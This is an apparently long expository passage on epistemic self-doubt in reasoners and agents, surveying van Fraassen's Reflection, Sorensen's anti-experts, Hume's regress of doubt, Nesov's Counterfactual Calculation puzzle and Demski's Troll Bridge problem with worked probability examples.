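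The reasoner can also represent errors it expects to make. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, Reflection, that rules out most such doubts. It says that, given that a person's future credence in a claim will be x, her present credence in it must be x. *Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen 2007) discusses two cases against it. Someone who expects to take a drug tomorrow that makes people sure they can fly should not conclude that she will be able to fly. Someone who ate eggs this morning should be confident now that she did, even though she will have forgotten in a year. Neither person violates a probability axiom. *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, an MIT thesis, also classifies violations of Reflection as self-doubt rather than incoherence.

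### Doubting a credence one holds now

Doubts about the present are harder to represent. A doctor diagnoses an embolism with a credence of 0.9 and then realizes that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She might think that when she is this tired and this sure, the probability of an embolism is only 0.7. That violates the present-tense version of van Fraassen's principle, Synchronic Reflection:

P(q | P(q) = x) = x

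The principle concerns what the reasoner takes its own credence to indicate about q, so it isn't a tautology. But it follows from coherence if the reasoner also knows exactly what its credences are. If its credence in q is x, such a reasoner is certain that P(q) = x. Supposing something it is already certain of doesn't change its credences, so its credence in q on the supposition that P(q) = x is still x.

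A reasoner who is not certain what his own credences are has some room to doubt their accuracy. In an example of Christensen's, a man planning a walk has a credence of 0.8 that tomorrow will be sunny. He suspects that he is too optimistic, and his credence in sun conditional on his having a credence of 0.8 is only 0.6. If he is 90% sure that his credence is 0.8, coherence requires his credence in sun to be between 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.64, so his actual credence of 0.8 is incoherent.

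A reasoner can coherently distrust a credence if it thinks it probably doesn't have that credence. Christensen imagines psychologists telling him that he quite likely has a credence of 0.0001 that he is the Messiah, as many people do. Supposing that he does have it, he should still put the probability that he is the Messiah below one in a million, since far more people have such thoughts than could be right. He concludes that Synchronic Reflection is not a general requirement of rationality, and that an ideally rational agent would not be certain of its own credences. But a reasoner that wants to correct a credence needs a fairly good idea of what it is, and the better its idea, the less it can coherently distrust that credence.

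### Anti-experts and the limit on self-criticism

The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls someone an anti-expert about a claim if she believes it when it is false and doesn't believe it when it is true. Thinking this about oneself is an extreme form of self-doubt. In one example, a neurologist learns that she is attached to a device that she has often seen make people believe their brains are in state S exactly when they are not. If she believes that her brain is in state S, she has reason to think it isn't, and if she doesn't believe it, she has reason to think it is. As Roush explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a consistent person who knows her own beliefs can't believe that she is an anti-expert. If she believes p and knows that she does, then being an anti-expert about p would mean that p is false, which contradicts her belief.

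Roush's entry also shows that much milder self-criticism runs into the same problem. Say that a reasoner is badly wrong about q if its credence in q is above 0.99 and q is false, or if its credence is below 0.01 and q is true. Now take a coherent reasoner that knows its credence in q to be above 0.99. The possibility that its credence is below 0.01 has probability 0, so it is badly wrong only if q is false:

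P(badly wrong) = P(not-q) = 1 − P(q) < 0.01

It therefore can't assign 5% probability to being badly wrong. If it did, its credence in q would have to be 0.95, but that credence is above 0.99.

A reasoner that is slightly unsure of its own credence in q can still assign only a small probability to being badly wrong. Suppose it is 98% sure that its credence is above 0.99. To be badly wrong, either q must be false, which has a probability below 0.01, or its credence must be below 0.01, which has a probability of at most 0.02, so the total is below 3%. To reach 5%, the reasoner would have to be less than 96% sure that its credence is above 0.99.

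This limit still allows considerable modesty. A reasoner with a credence of 0.99 in each of 1,000 claims should expect ten of them to be false. It can give a 5% probability to a shared fault that has made it wrong about 100 of them, as long as it expects only about five false claims if there is no such fault. But if it knows its credences, it can't expect fifty of the claims to be false, because the expected number of false claims is the sum of its credences that each claim is false.

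Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can’t Believe I’m Stupid*, distinguish an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth particularly well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to be positively wrong. They prove limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably take herself to be about a subject. They measure inaccuracy by the Brier score, which averages the squared distance between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one). For a reasoner that knows its credences, the limit is easy to derive. If its credence in a claim is x, the squared error it expects is

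x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x)

This is never more than 0.25, the score of someone who gives every claim a credence of 0.5. A coherent reasoner that knows its credences can therefore think they carry little information, but not that they are worse than having no opinion.

### How news of past errors can change a present belief

Egan and Elga treat the limit as a reason to revise one's beliefs. Professor X, a geologist, studies Professor Z's record and concludes that Z's geological beliefs are highly inaccurate. She then learns that she is Z. They think she should change her geological opinions until she is no longer an anti-expert, because her past errors are evidence that her present views are wrong.

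Roush objects that this leaves X without a reason to change. If X can't give any credence to being an anti-expert now, and attributes the errors only to an earlier self, she has found nothing wrong with her current views. Roush makes the same complaint about the case of a teacher whose memory is getting worse. Egan and Elga point out that a teacher who has allowed for this might be only 90% sure that a student's name is Sarah, instead of 99%, and should react more strongly when he hears someone call her Kate. If hearing this is 20 times as likely when her name isn't Sarah as when it is, his credence should fall from 0.90 to 0.31, whereas from 0.99 it would fall only to 0.83. Their point is correct, but as Roush says, it doesn't explain how the news about his memory lowered his credence from 0.99 to 0.90.

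Conditionalization can supply that step in some cases. Suppose X remembers believing that a rock layer is volcanic but has forgotten why. She then learns that her earlier self was wrong about four in five such questions, which makes that belief evidence that the layer is not volcanic. As long as X previously considered so bad a record very unlikely, she can coherently lower her credence from 0.9 to 0.2. She never has to disapprove of her current credence, because she treats her earlier belief as an unreliable advisor's opinion.

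This doesn't work if X still has the rock samples in front of her and her credences already fully reflect that evidence. Like the cargo pilot's gauge readings, the samples support the same conclusion whatever the state of the person examining them. X should doubt her step from the samples to the conclusion, but conditionalization assumes that step is correct.

A coherent forecaster faces a related restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* cite the statistician Philip Dawid's 1982 result that a forecaster who makes a series of forecasts must not revise them because a finite track record suggests, however strongly, that they are miscalibrated. Each forecast is already supposed to take the record so far into account, so revising it again for the same reason would be incoherent.

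Some philosophers avoid these limits by using two functions. Roush's equation compares a person's credences with a separate objective probability. Under another principle, a person should adopt the credence she thinks a maximally rational subject would have in her situation. The tired doctor can then know that her credence is 0.9 and coherently believe that it should be 0.7, because the two figures belong to different functions. But if the maximally rational subject obeys the probability axioms, it is certain of every theorem, so under this principle the drugged logician should be certain of T. The maximally rational subject may also be unsure that it is maximally rational, and the philosopher Adam Elga has revised the principle to allow for that.

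*Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (Bommarito, 2010) rejects the conclusion that nobody should ever believe they are an anti-expert, and describes cases in which real people become more rational by believing they are anti-experts. This is compatible with the proofs, which concern coherent agents, because most people are neither coherent nor well informed about their own credences.

### The calculation under way

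A reasoner that learns E and wants a new credence in H has to divide P(H and E) by P(E). Its probability function can include the physical event that this division goes wrong, and can give that event a probability of 0.1. But this figure has no effect on the division. If the processor fails, it stores the wrong quotient all the same. The reasoner can allow for the risk only by doing another calculation on the result, and that calculation may also go wrong. The function can therefore represent a fault in any particular step, but only from the outside, and the reasoner always has to take at least one step without correcting for its possible failure. (A logical inductor's self-trust doesn't cover this kind of fault either.)

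It might seem simpler to include a general claim W, "my reasoning is weak", and to require that accepting it lower every credence. The philosopher John Vickers tried a rule of this kind:

P(X | P(X) = p and W) < p

Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, explain why it fails. X can be any claim, so it can be W. W is certain given W, so the left side is 1 and p would have to be greater than 1. They avoid the contradiction by tying each judgment of weakness to a particular conclusion and the reasoning behind it. A doubt then never covers the reasoning that produced it, so only a further doubt can cover that reasoning.

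Hume described this regress in the eighteenth century, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*. He wrote that the rules of arithmetic are infallible but that people make mistakes in applying them. Merchants therefore arrange their accounts so that errors show up, rather than relying on an accountant's skill alone. Hume concluded that "all knowledge degenerates into probability". He applied this even to the addition of two small numbers, because a long sum consists of such additions, and if each one were certain, the total would be certain too. His argument allows the doubt about a single addition to be tiny. If each of 1,000 additions has a one in 100,000 chance of error, the total has about a 1% chance of being wrong.

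Hume then argued that when a person lowers her confidence to allow for her mistakes, her estimate of her own fallibility could also be mistaken. He thought she must lower her confidence again to allow for that, then again for the possibility of error in that correction, and so on without end. Even if each correction is small and favours her original opinion, he argued, the result must be "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

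### Why the regress need not destroy a belief

One common reading of Hume multiplies the original probability by a factor below 1 for each new doubt. If every factor is 0.9, the product falls below 1% after 44 factors and approaches 0. But if the doubts shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, the product approaches a positive number. For example, 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 and so on approaches about 0.89. The product of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on still approaches 0, because the doubts of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite.

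The philosopher W. V. Quine used this point against Hume. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, consider it irrelevant because Hume was describing a continuing loss, not this special case. Quine's point does show that the probability doesn't logically have to fall to 0. But it gives no reason to expect the doubts to shrink, and estimating how often one makes mistakes in arithmetic may well be harder than doing the arithmetic.

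Peijnenburg and Atkinson's own objection is that multiplication is the wrong operation. In their example, someone adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand. Let A be the claim that the sum is 500,500, and B the claim that A is probably true. The probability of A is then

P(A) = P(A | B) P(B) + P(A | not-B) P(not-B)

The multiplying approach leaves out the second term, which amounts to assuming that A is false whenever B is. But a person may have the right total even if their calculation doesn't deserve much trust. The probability of B depends in the same way on C, the claim that B is probably true, and so on up the chain. If every claim has a probability of 0.9 when the next one is true and 0.5 when it is false, the probability of A falls with each new doubt but levels off at 5/6.

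| Rule | 1 judgment | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0.9 each time | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.349 | 0 |
| Multiply by 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| Average 0.9 and 0.5, starting from full trust | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.844 | 0.835 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Average 0.8 and 0.3, starting from a trust of 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.588 | 0.597 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

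In the last row the probability rises as the chain gets longer. If a is the probability of each claim when the next one is true, and b its probability when the next one is false, then in both averaging rows the limit is

b / (1 − a + b)

As long as a is below 1, the limit is 0 only if b is 0, which means that a failure at any level would make the claim below it certainly false. The limit doesn't depend on the initial trust at the top of the chain. Each further doubt also matters less than the one before. In the third row, each correction is 40% as large as the previous one. Peijnenburg and Atkinson suggest that Hume mistook the shrinking influence of the doubts for a decline in the probability of the original claim.

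Roush and colleagues add that a doubt can raise a credence even at the first step. Learning that one may have made a mistake doesn't by itself show whether one's credence was too high or too low. A person who is 80% sure of a claim may come to think there is a 30% chance that she reasoned badly. If she tends to be too cautious, and her credence should be 0.95 when she has reasoned badly, her new credence is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.85.

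They also point out a tension in Hume's argument. It seems to rest on the principle that a person who doubts her reasoning should become less sure of its result. Her first correction lowered her confidence in the original claim, so if she now doubts that correction, by the same principle she should give it less weight and regain some of her confidence. To get a decrease every time, Hume has to assume that she always underestimates how unreliable she is. That may be true of a particular person, but establishing it requires evidence about her record.

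A reasoner can account for uncertainty about its own reliability without an infinite series of calculations. Suppose it gives a 50% probability to being right 99% of the time, 30% to being right 80% of the time, and 20% to being right 60% of the time. Its credence in a single verdict should be the average, 0.855. If it is also unsure about these weights, it can average over the possible weights, and it can repeat this for any number of levels. Every average lies between 0.60 and 0.99, and the final result is a single number.

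### When the correction may go wrong too

These replies show that Hume's conclusion doesn't follow from the rules of probability. But they all assume that the reasoner averages correctly, which was the ability in doubt.

Suppose a processor swaps the credences in H and not-H in one calculation out of ten, storing, for example, 0.1 for H instead of 0.9. Suppose also that 0.9 and 0.1 were equally likely beforehand to be the correct result. A reasoner that finds 0.9 in its memory should allow for the swap and adopt 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But the same processor calculates the 0.82, and may store 0.18 instead. If the reasoner finds 0.82 in its memory, it should adopt 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18, or about 0.76. After ten rounds of correction its credence would be about 0.54, and further rounds would bring it closer to 0.5. This resembles Hume's extinction of belief, except that the reasoner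 ends up undecided rather than sure that H is false.

The reasoner should therefore stop early. Without correction, the answer it favours is right 82% of the time, though its stated credence is 0.9. With one correction, the favoured answer is right only 76% of the time, because making the correction creates another chance for a swap. The expected squared error rises from about 0.15 to 0.19. An engineer could avoid this increase by calculating the 0.82 on a sound machine and storing it in a table, provided the reasoner could look it up without using the faulty processor.

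This supports another objection to Hume. *Hume's pivotal argument, and his supposed obligation of reason* denies that reason obliges anyone to keep repeating the doubt. A reasoner has grounds for another check when it has relevant evidence and a method likely to improve the result. In the processor example, the reasoner has neither after the first correction, which already makes the result worse.

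Hume didn't think the regress destroys anyone's beliefs. He wrote that after the original judgment and its first correction, the thinking becomes strained and unnatural, and further doubts lose their influence even though the principle behind them is the same. He took this to show that belief depends more on feeling and custom than on reasoning. This is a plausible explanation of why people stop, but a machine that can run the same correction a million times without strain would need some other reason to stop.

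### What each remedy costs

The calculations for the regress also require that a reasoner can be unsure of its original claim. This is possible for a contingent claim, but the sum of the first thousand numbers is a matter of arithmetic. Any intermediate probability for it violates the probability axioms, as do the figures of 0.9 and 0.5 that Peijnenburg and Atkinson use.

Garber's approach, which Christensen considered for the drugged logician, treats theorems as sentences with no internal structure. The function can then give any credence to "8,633 is prime" and any credence to "8,633 is 89 × 97", but it no longer represents how the two are related. It could coherently give each a credence of 0.9 and their conjunction 0.8, unless someone adds the fact that one excludes the other. Adding every such fact would restore the certainties that the approach was supposed to remove. Roush and colleagues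 doubt that anyone can coherently revise credences in logical truths without hiding in this way that they are logical truths. The method therefore suits a reasoner that doubts a few particular results and trusts the logic that connects them.

Another remedy, which Staffel and De Bona use, keeps the structure of the sentences and adds worlds in which logic or arithmetic fails. Williams (2017), in *Rational Illogicality*, uses disagreements about logic to argue for such worlds. The liar sentence, which states that it is not true, leads to a contradiction through steps that all look valid. Suppose Ada responds by rejecting the classical law that every sentence or its negation holds, at least for the liar sentence, while Beth keeps the law and rejects a principle about truth. Someone who finds both cases strong might give this instance of the law a credence of 0.5. Ada thinks rationality requires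 a credence of 0 and Beth thinks it requires 1, so both consider 0.5 irrational. Williams thinks 0.5 is the most reasonable response. In his view, the facts of logic determine which credence would be most accurate, but not which is rational for someone who doesn't know those facts. The same is true of facts about a person's whereabouts.

Williams supports this by examining a popular argument for the axioms. If a person's credences violate the axioms, other credences would be closer to the truth in every logically possible world. For example, 8,633 is composite in every such world, so a credence of 0.41 that it is prime and 0.59 that it is composite has a total squared error of about 0.34, while credences of 0 and 1 have an error of 0. But the person with the first credences may not have ruled out that the number is prime. If it were prime, her error would be about 0.70, and the error of the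 alternative would be 2. The alternative is therefore not better in every world that is possible as far as she knows, so the argument gives her no reason to switch.

The drawbacks of this remedy depend on how many worlds one adds. Williams defines a world as any assignment of truth values to propositions. If a reasoner has ruled out none of these worlds, every set of credences between 0 and 1 counts as coherent, even 0.9 in a claim and 0.9 in its negation. (To produce such credences, one can pick a world by labeling each proposition true or false at random, with the desired probabilities.) Any further constraint on the reasoner's credences must come from ruling out worlds, which takes reasoning that may itself contain mistakes.

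The error model can also belong to an outside observer, as it does when researchers model a reasoner as a noisy process. Unlike the machine, the observer doesn't need to use the faulty calculation. But it can coherently criticize the machine's credences only if its own are different. Christensen shows why with a man whose credences about the weather happen to be close to his wife's. He is nearly certain, and right, that she gives sunshine a credence of 0.8, and he thinks that when she does, the probability of sun is only 0.6. Coherence requires his own credence to be near 0.6, but it is close to hers, so he is just as incoherent as the man who doubts his own optimism. An observer with the same credences as the machine it monitors would be incoherent in the same way if it criticized them. To reach different credences, it needs other evidence or another way of calculating.

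The observer may also miscalculate, and its probability function has the same limits as the machine's. A second observer can check the first, but the machine gains nothing from either until it uses their reports. If the machine reads that its verdict has only a 56% chance of being right and calculates a new credence from that figure, the result again depends on its own processor. An engineer can remove that step by letting the observer's credence replace the machine's directly, and the machine then no longer decides how far to trust its own answer.

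## Does a computed answer hold in counterfactual situations?

A reasoner that trusts a calculation usually treats the result as a fact, and the facts of arithmetic are the same in every situation. The reasoner may therefore apply the result even to situations that never happened, including those in which the same calculation would have given a different answer. In 2011 Vladimir Nesov, who works on decision theory, devised a puzzle about this called Counterfactual Calculation.

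A student has to say whether Q, a formula too complicated for her to work out, is even. She has no prior reason to expect it to be even rather than odd. She has an old calculator that is right 99% of the time and makes its errors at random. She types in Q, the display shows "even", and she writes "even" on her test sheet with credence 0.99. Then Omega, a trustworthy and all-powerful device used in many such puzzles, appears and asks her to consider the situation where she typed the same Q into the same calculator on the same occasion and the display showed "odd". In that situation, Omega will write on the test sheet whatever answer she chooses now, and nothing her counterfactual self does will change it. Should she choose "even" or "odd"?

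### Three ways to choose the answer

The student could use the same credence for the counterfactual situation. Q is the same formula in both situations, so if it is even in one, it is even in the other, and the calculator that showed "odd" made a mistake. Since she is 99% sure that Q is even, she should order "even".

This ignores how often her order would matter. If Q is even, the calculator shows "odd" only 1% of the time, but if Q is odd, it does so 99% of the time. Weighting her credences by these frequencies produces a tie:

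"even": 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

"odd": 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

One reader of the puzzle broke the tie by cautiously choosing "odd", preferring a likely small loss to an unlikely large one. Ordering "odd" will probably spoil the sheet in 1% of possible situations, while ordering "even" carries a small risk of spoiling it in the other 99%.

Alternatively, the student could ask which policy she should have chosen before she typed anything, when Q was equally likely to be even or odd. Ordering "odd" produces a correct sheet if Q is odd and the calculator shows "odd", which has probability 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. Ordering "even" produces one if Q is even and the calculator shows "odd", which has probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. So "odd" is now better by 99 to 1. Under updateless decision theory, an agent should reason this way and follow the policy that looked best before it made any observations.

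Counting students helps show why the answers differ. Suppose 10,000 students get one formula each, and half the formulas are even. The calculator shows "even" to 5,000 students, and 4,950 of them have an even formula. If Omega pays each of them for naming the true parity of her own formula, they should all say "even". Now suppose Omega also works out what each of the 5,000 students who saw "odd" would have ordered if she had seen "even", and writes that on her sheet. If the students are disposed to order "odd", 4,950 of these sheets will be right. If they are disposed to order "even", only 50 will be. Adding the 4,950 correct sheets from the students who saw "even", the total over all 10,000 sheets is 9,900 if they are disposed to order "odd" and 5,000 if they are disposed to order "even".

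Nesov's wording supports the policy calculation, because Omega changes the sheet in every possible situation that fits the description. As far as the student could tell beforehand, Q is odd in 99% of those situations. But she should expect "odd" to be the wrong answer for her own Q.

The same thing happens with 8,633. Suppose the sober reasoner correctly finds that the number is composite, and Omega then asks what to write in the situation where the reasoner's division returned "prime". With the same starting credence and error rates as before, the policy calculation gives 0.41 × 0.995, or about 0.41, for "prime" and 0.59 × 0.05, or about 0.03, for "composite". The reasoner should therefore tell Omega to write "prime", although 8,633 is composite whatever the division returns. This policy gives the wrong answer for 8,633 but does well over the many numbers that look like it.

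### What stays the same when the display changes

Suppose someone guesses heads and a fair coin lands tails. If he had guessed tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails. This answer changes the guess and holds the result of the toss fixed. One could instead hold fixed the fact that the guess and the result differ, and conclude that the coin would have landed heads. That conclusion is silly, but the probabilities alone don't rule it out, because whether the guess and the result differ is just as independent of the guess as the result is. Ruling it out requires knowing what causes what.

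The student faces the same choice. She can assume that Q has the same parity in the counterfactual situation, so the calculator is wrong there, or that the calculator is still right, so Q is odd there. Causal knowledge favours keeping the parity the same, because a random fault could have changed the display but nothing could have changed the parity. Another reader of the puzzle suggested that she should order "even" if Omega changes only the display, but "odd" if Omega repairs a fault inside the calculator and the display changes to "odd" as a result.

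She shouldn't treat the counterfactual display as a second reading. If she typed Q in again and saw "odd", the two readings would cancel out and her credence would return to 0.5. But Omega picked this situation because its display differs from hers, so hearing about it gives her no evidence about Q.

### Knowledge from observation and knowledge from logic

Nesov calls what the student learns from the display observational knowledge, in contrast to logical knowledge, which a person gets by thinking. People normally expect logical knowledge to apply in every situation. If the student had proved that Q is even, she would assume it was even in any situation she could describe. But her knowledge from the display seems to apply only to situations in which the display showed "even". Nesov wants to know why, and whether some of what people call logical knowledge has the same limitation. He isn't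 satisfied with updateless decision theory's suggestion that the display gives her only a reason to bet a certain way and no knowledge, because she does seem to learn the answer.

The puzzle works equally well with a physical fact. One reader replaced Q with a coin in a sealed box and the calculator with a scanner that is right 99% of the time, and Nesov agreed that nothing important had changed. However, the coin could have landed either way, whereas if Q is even, it could not have been odd. The policy calculation still gives situations in which Q is odd a weight of one half, so the puzzle, like the instrument method, applies only to reasoners that are not logically omniscient.

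The same reader also doubted that any knowledge is purely logical. Even to check that 2 + 2 is even, a person has to do something, such as picture two pairs of dots or go through a proof line by line. Either way, she relies on her brain, which is an imperfect calculator too. If her counterfactual self's brain had produced a different answer, the reader would want that answer written on the counterfactual test sheet.

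Nesov partly agreed, but replied that a reasoner still has to use some procedure to think about the flaws in its ways of getting knowledge, and that logic belongs to the level at which it simply carries out this procedure. He said he didn't know how to fit the two ideas together. Similarly, a reasoner that corrects for its own faults can't correct every step.

To test the contrast further, Nesov proposed a variant in which the student establishes that Q is even using a proof method that fails only once in a trillion times, instead of her calculator. In the counterfactual situation, she has only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it shows "odd". The table gives the support for each order under the three methods.

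| Method | Calculator: "even" | Calculator: "odd" | Proof: "even" | Proof: "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the credence over | 0.99 | 0.01 | almost 1 | one in a trillion |
| Weight it by the display | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.1 | less than one in a trillion |
| Choose a policy beforehand | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Weighting now strongly favours "even" instead of producing a tie, but the policy calculation still favours "odd" by 9 to 1. Nesov concluded that even logical knowledge seems to apply only to the event that produced it, so in the counterfactual one should trust the old calculator over one's own proof.

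This surprising conclusion depends on how far Omega's power extends. Omega applies the student's order to every situation in which the old calculator shows "odd", including those in which Q is odd and a proof that it is even would be a one-in-a-trillion mistake. If Omega changed only situations in which Q has its actual parity, she should follow her proof. The variant gives a good reason not to build a policy on a result that might be mistaken, but it doesn't show that the parity of Q differs between situations. Whether the calculator errs is a fact about the world and can differ between situations, but the parity of Q is a fact about logic. It varies in these calculations only because the student didn't know it when she would have chosen her policy.

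### An agent that distrusts its own logic

The student can think about her calculator without using it. In Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, the possible fault is instead in the logic an agent uses to decide what to do.

The agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll under it. Crossing safely is worth +10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses and its proof system, Peano arithmetic, is inconsistent (proves a contradiction), the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent knows its own program. It looks for proofs of statements such as "if the agent crosses, it gets +10", takes the action with the highest proved value, and stays put by default.

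The agent proves that crossing the bridge would be fatal, even though the bridge is safe if Peano arithmetic is consistent, as most people who have thought about it believe. The proof is surprising because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so one might expect the agent to be unsure what would happen if it crossed. This limit is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains.

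The proof relies on Löb's theorem. For any sentence S, one might expect a good proof system to prove "if S is provable, then S is true". Löb's theorem says that a system like Peano arithmetic proves this only for sentences that it also proves outright. So to show that the system proves S, it is enough to show that the system proves "if S is provable, then S is true". (When S is a contradiction, this gives Gödel's theorem.)

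Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the system proves S.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Its program crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing gives a better result, say +10.
3. The system now proves both that crossing gives −10 and that it gives +10. Since the agent can't get both, the system proves that it doesn't cross.
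4. The system can also check that the agent's program, having found a proof of +10, crosses. So it proves that the agent crosses as well, and is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

Steps 2 to 5 show that if the system proves S, then S is true, meaning that the agent gets −10 if it crosses. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves S. The agent finds that proof, along with a proof that staying put gives 0, so it stays put.

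A reader of *Troll Bridge* noticed a gap in the original proof. The proof starts by supposing that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem inside that supposition, which is not valid in general. The steps above avoid this problem by first supposing that the system proves S.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the agent never crosses, and S is true only because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. In that case, S is a poor guide to what would happen if the agent crossed.

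### When the agent can weigh risks

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would collapse. He doesn't object to its decision to stay put in this version, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't cross a bridge whose safety it can't prove. He gives a second version in which the same certainty leads to a plainly bad decision.

This agent assigns probabilities, giving 0 to anything its logic refutes, and usually takes the action with the higher expected value. If it thought there was one chance in 1,000 that crossing would be fatal, crossing would be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. But the agent also follows a "chicken rule", which makes it take any action to which it assigns probability 0. The rule prevents the agent from being certain beforehand that it won't do something. Without the rule, the agent might reject a good action because of a spurious proof, in which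 "I won't do this" makes any claim about the consequences of doing it trivially true. The troll now destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

Suppose the agent can prove S, that crossing gives −10. It will then prefer to stay put, so it would cross only if the chicken rule made it, and then the troll would destroy the bridge. So if S is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem again implies that S is provable. The agent becomes certain that crossing gives −10, however unlikely it would otherwise consider an inconsistency. It would stay put even if the bridge's destruction were worth only −0.000001 and crossing safely were still worth 10.

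Demski reports that an agent using logical induction may do no better. It might cross many such bridges, collect +10 each time and seem to have learned that crossing is safe, then stop crossing when it finds the proof. He leaves out the details of this case, and at least one other researcher has doubted that the argument applies to logical inductors without further care.

### Reading one's own action as a symptom

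In both versions the agent asks what it would learn about itself if it saw itself crossing. A consistent agent of this kind never crosses, so the agent concludes that if it crossed, its logic would have to be faulty. Demski compares this to Smoking Lesion, a standard problem in decision theory in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Someone who treats her own smoking as evidence about her health may refuse to smoke, even though refusing doesn't remove the lesion. The bridge agent likewise treats its action as an observation, and reasons as if not crossing could keep arithmetic consistent.

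A physical fault can produce the same kind of trap. Suppose one machine in 1,000 has a faulty processor, faulty machines always cross, and the troll destroys the bridge if the machine crossing it is faulty. If all sound machines cross too, a machine that crosses has only a 0.1% chance of being faulty. Crossing is then worth 9.98, so sound machines have good reason to keep crossing. If no sound machine crosses, any machine that does is certainly faulty. Crossing then looks like a loss of 10, so sound machines continue to stay put.

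The bridge agent ends up in the bad pattern because of Löb's theorem. A proof that crossing is fatal would keep every consistent agent off the bridge and so make its own conclusion true, which is all the theorem requires. The agent can't reach the good pattern this way. If it proved that crossing gives +10, it would cross, and its proof system could then prove its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

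Demski also shows that occasional random actions don't help. Suppose the agent sometimes crosses at random to learn what happens, and the troll destroys the bridge then too. The argument still works, because an agent that had proved crossing to be fatal would cross only at random or because of the chicken rule. Once it stops crossing deliberately, every crossing it sees ends with the bridge destroyed, so its experience seems to confirm the proof. A random slip that pushed the agent onto the bridge would have the same effect. To avoid the trap, the agent must therefore treat the error as a physical event and also avoid taking its own deliberate choice as evidence that such an event has occurred.

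An agent that learns only from rewards and never reasons about its own program can escape more easily. If it starts out expecting crossing to be good, it crosses deliberately, gets +10 and keeps crossing.

### Proposed ways across the bridge

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* think the agent reasons correctly. If an agent that requires proof crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system could prove its own consistency, so the agent is right not to cross. Demski grants that this may be a fair defence of the agent that acts only on proofs. The defence doesn't apply to the agent that weighs risks, which could cross without having proved anything about its own consistency.

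He illustrates the mistake with chess. Suppose a player could force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would play the next few moves badly, and that she should therefore not make the move. In discussion, Demski conceded that such reasoning can be sensible. A player whose skill varies from day to day may rightly take a strange impulse as a sign that she is playing badly that day. But she needs a reason to think the move is bad other than her expectation of playing badly afterwards, because that expectation already assumes the move is bad.

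Another proposal separates the agent's point of view from an observer's. An observer who knows the agent's program and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect a collapse. The agent, when deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause and disregard what crossing would imply about its logic. Demski agrees that the agent is wrong to use an observer's reasoning when deciding. It is hard to say in general which implications the agent should disregard. We can use causal knowledge to determine what stays the same when a guess about a coin changes, but there is no accepted account of what should stay the same when an agent supposes that its own program had a different output.

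The agent might also stop thinking before it finds the proof. One reader said he is generally reasonable, so he would expect to cross safely and would not think about it further. Demski replies that the agent needs a rule for when to stop. The harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its conclusions are least reliable. If it wrongly decides that a line of thought is harmful, it will never follow that thought far enough to discover the mistake.

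The same reader suggested letting the agent return to its earlier state of belief after a harmful thought and then avoid that thought. Demski objects that the restored state must differ from the original, or the agent would think the same thing again, and the difference may reveal what it was supposed to forget. Forgetting can also come too late. Suppose Omega rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has ever realized this. An agent that realizes it and then forgets no longer knows which action to take, and Omega may still punish it.

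Dropping the chicken rule would block the argument against the agent that weighs risks, but it would allow the spurious proofs that the rule was meant to prevent. Demski considers those proofs much more common. Changing what the agent does in a tie doesn't help, because one can change the troll's rule to match. He also takes seriously the possibility that the problem is too hard and that any agent that reasons logically will be vulnerable to it.

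Demski prefers an agent that learns from experience what its actions lead to. If it has crossed many similar bridges safely, it should expect to cross the next one safely, even if its logic would imply otherwise. Its expectations have to be accurate when it takes the action, but they don't have to agree with every "if" statement it could prove about actions it doesn't take. Another participant worried that an agent willing to disregard a proof here would disregard good proofs elsewhere. Demski replied that any solution must give up some agreement with proofs, because an agent whose expectations always follow them will stay off the bridge.

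On this approach, the agent treats the danger of crossing as a fact about the world, which it can estimate from its record, rather than trying to deduce it from its own program. That seems right for slips and hardware faults, whose rates are learned from experience. The approach helps less with a bridge unlike any the agent has crossed before, because the agent has no relevant record and the proof that crossing is fatal may be its only specific prediction.

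## Should a reasoner's doubt overrule its conclusion?

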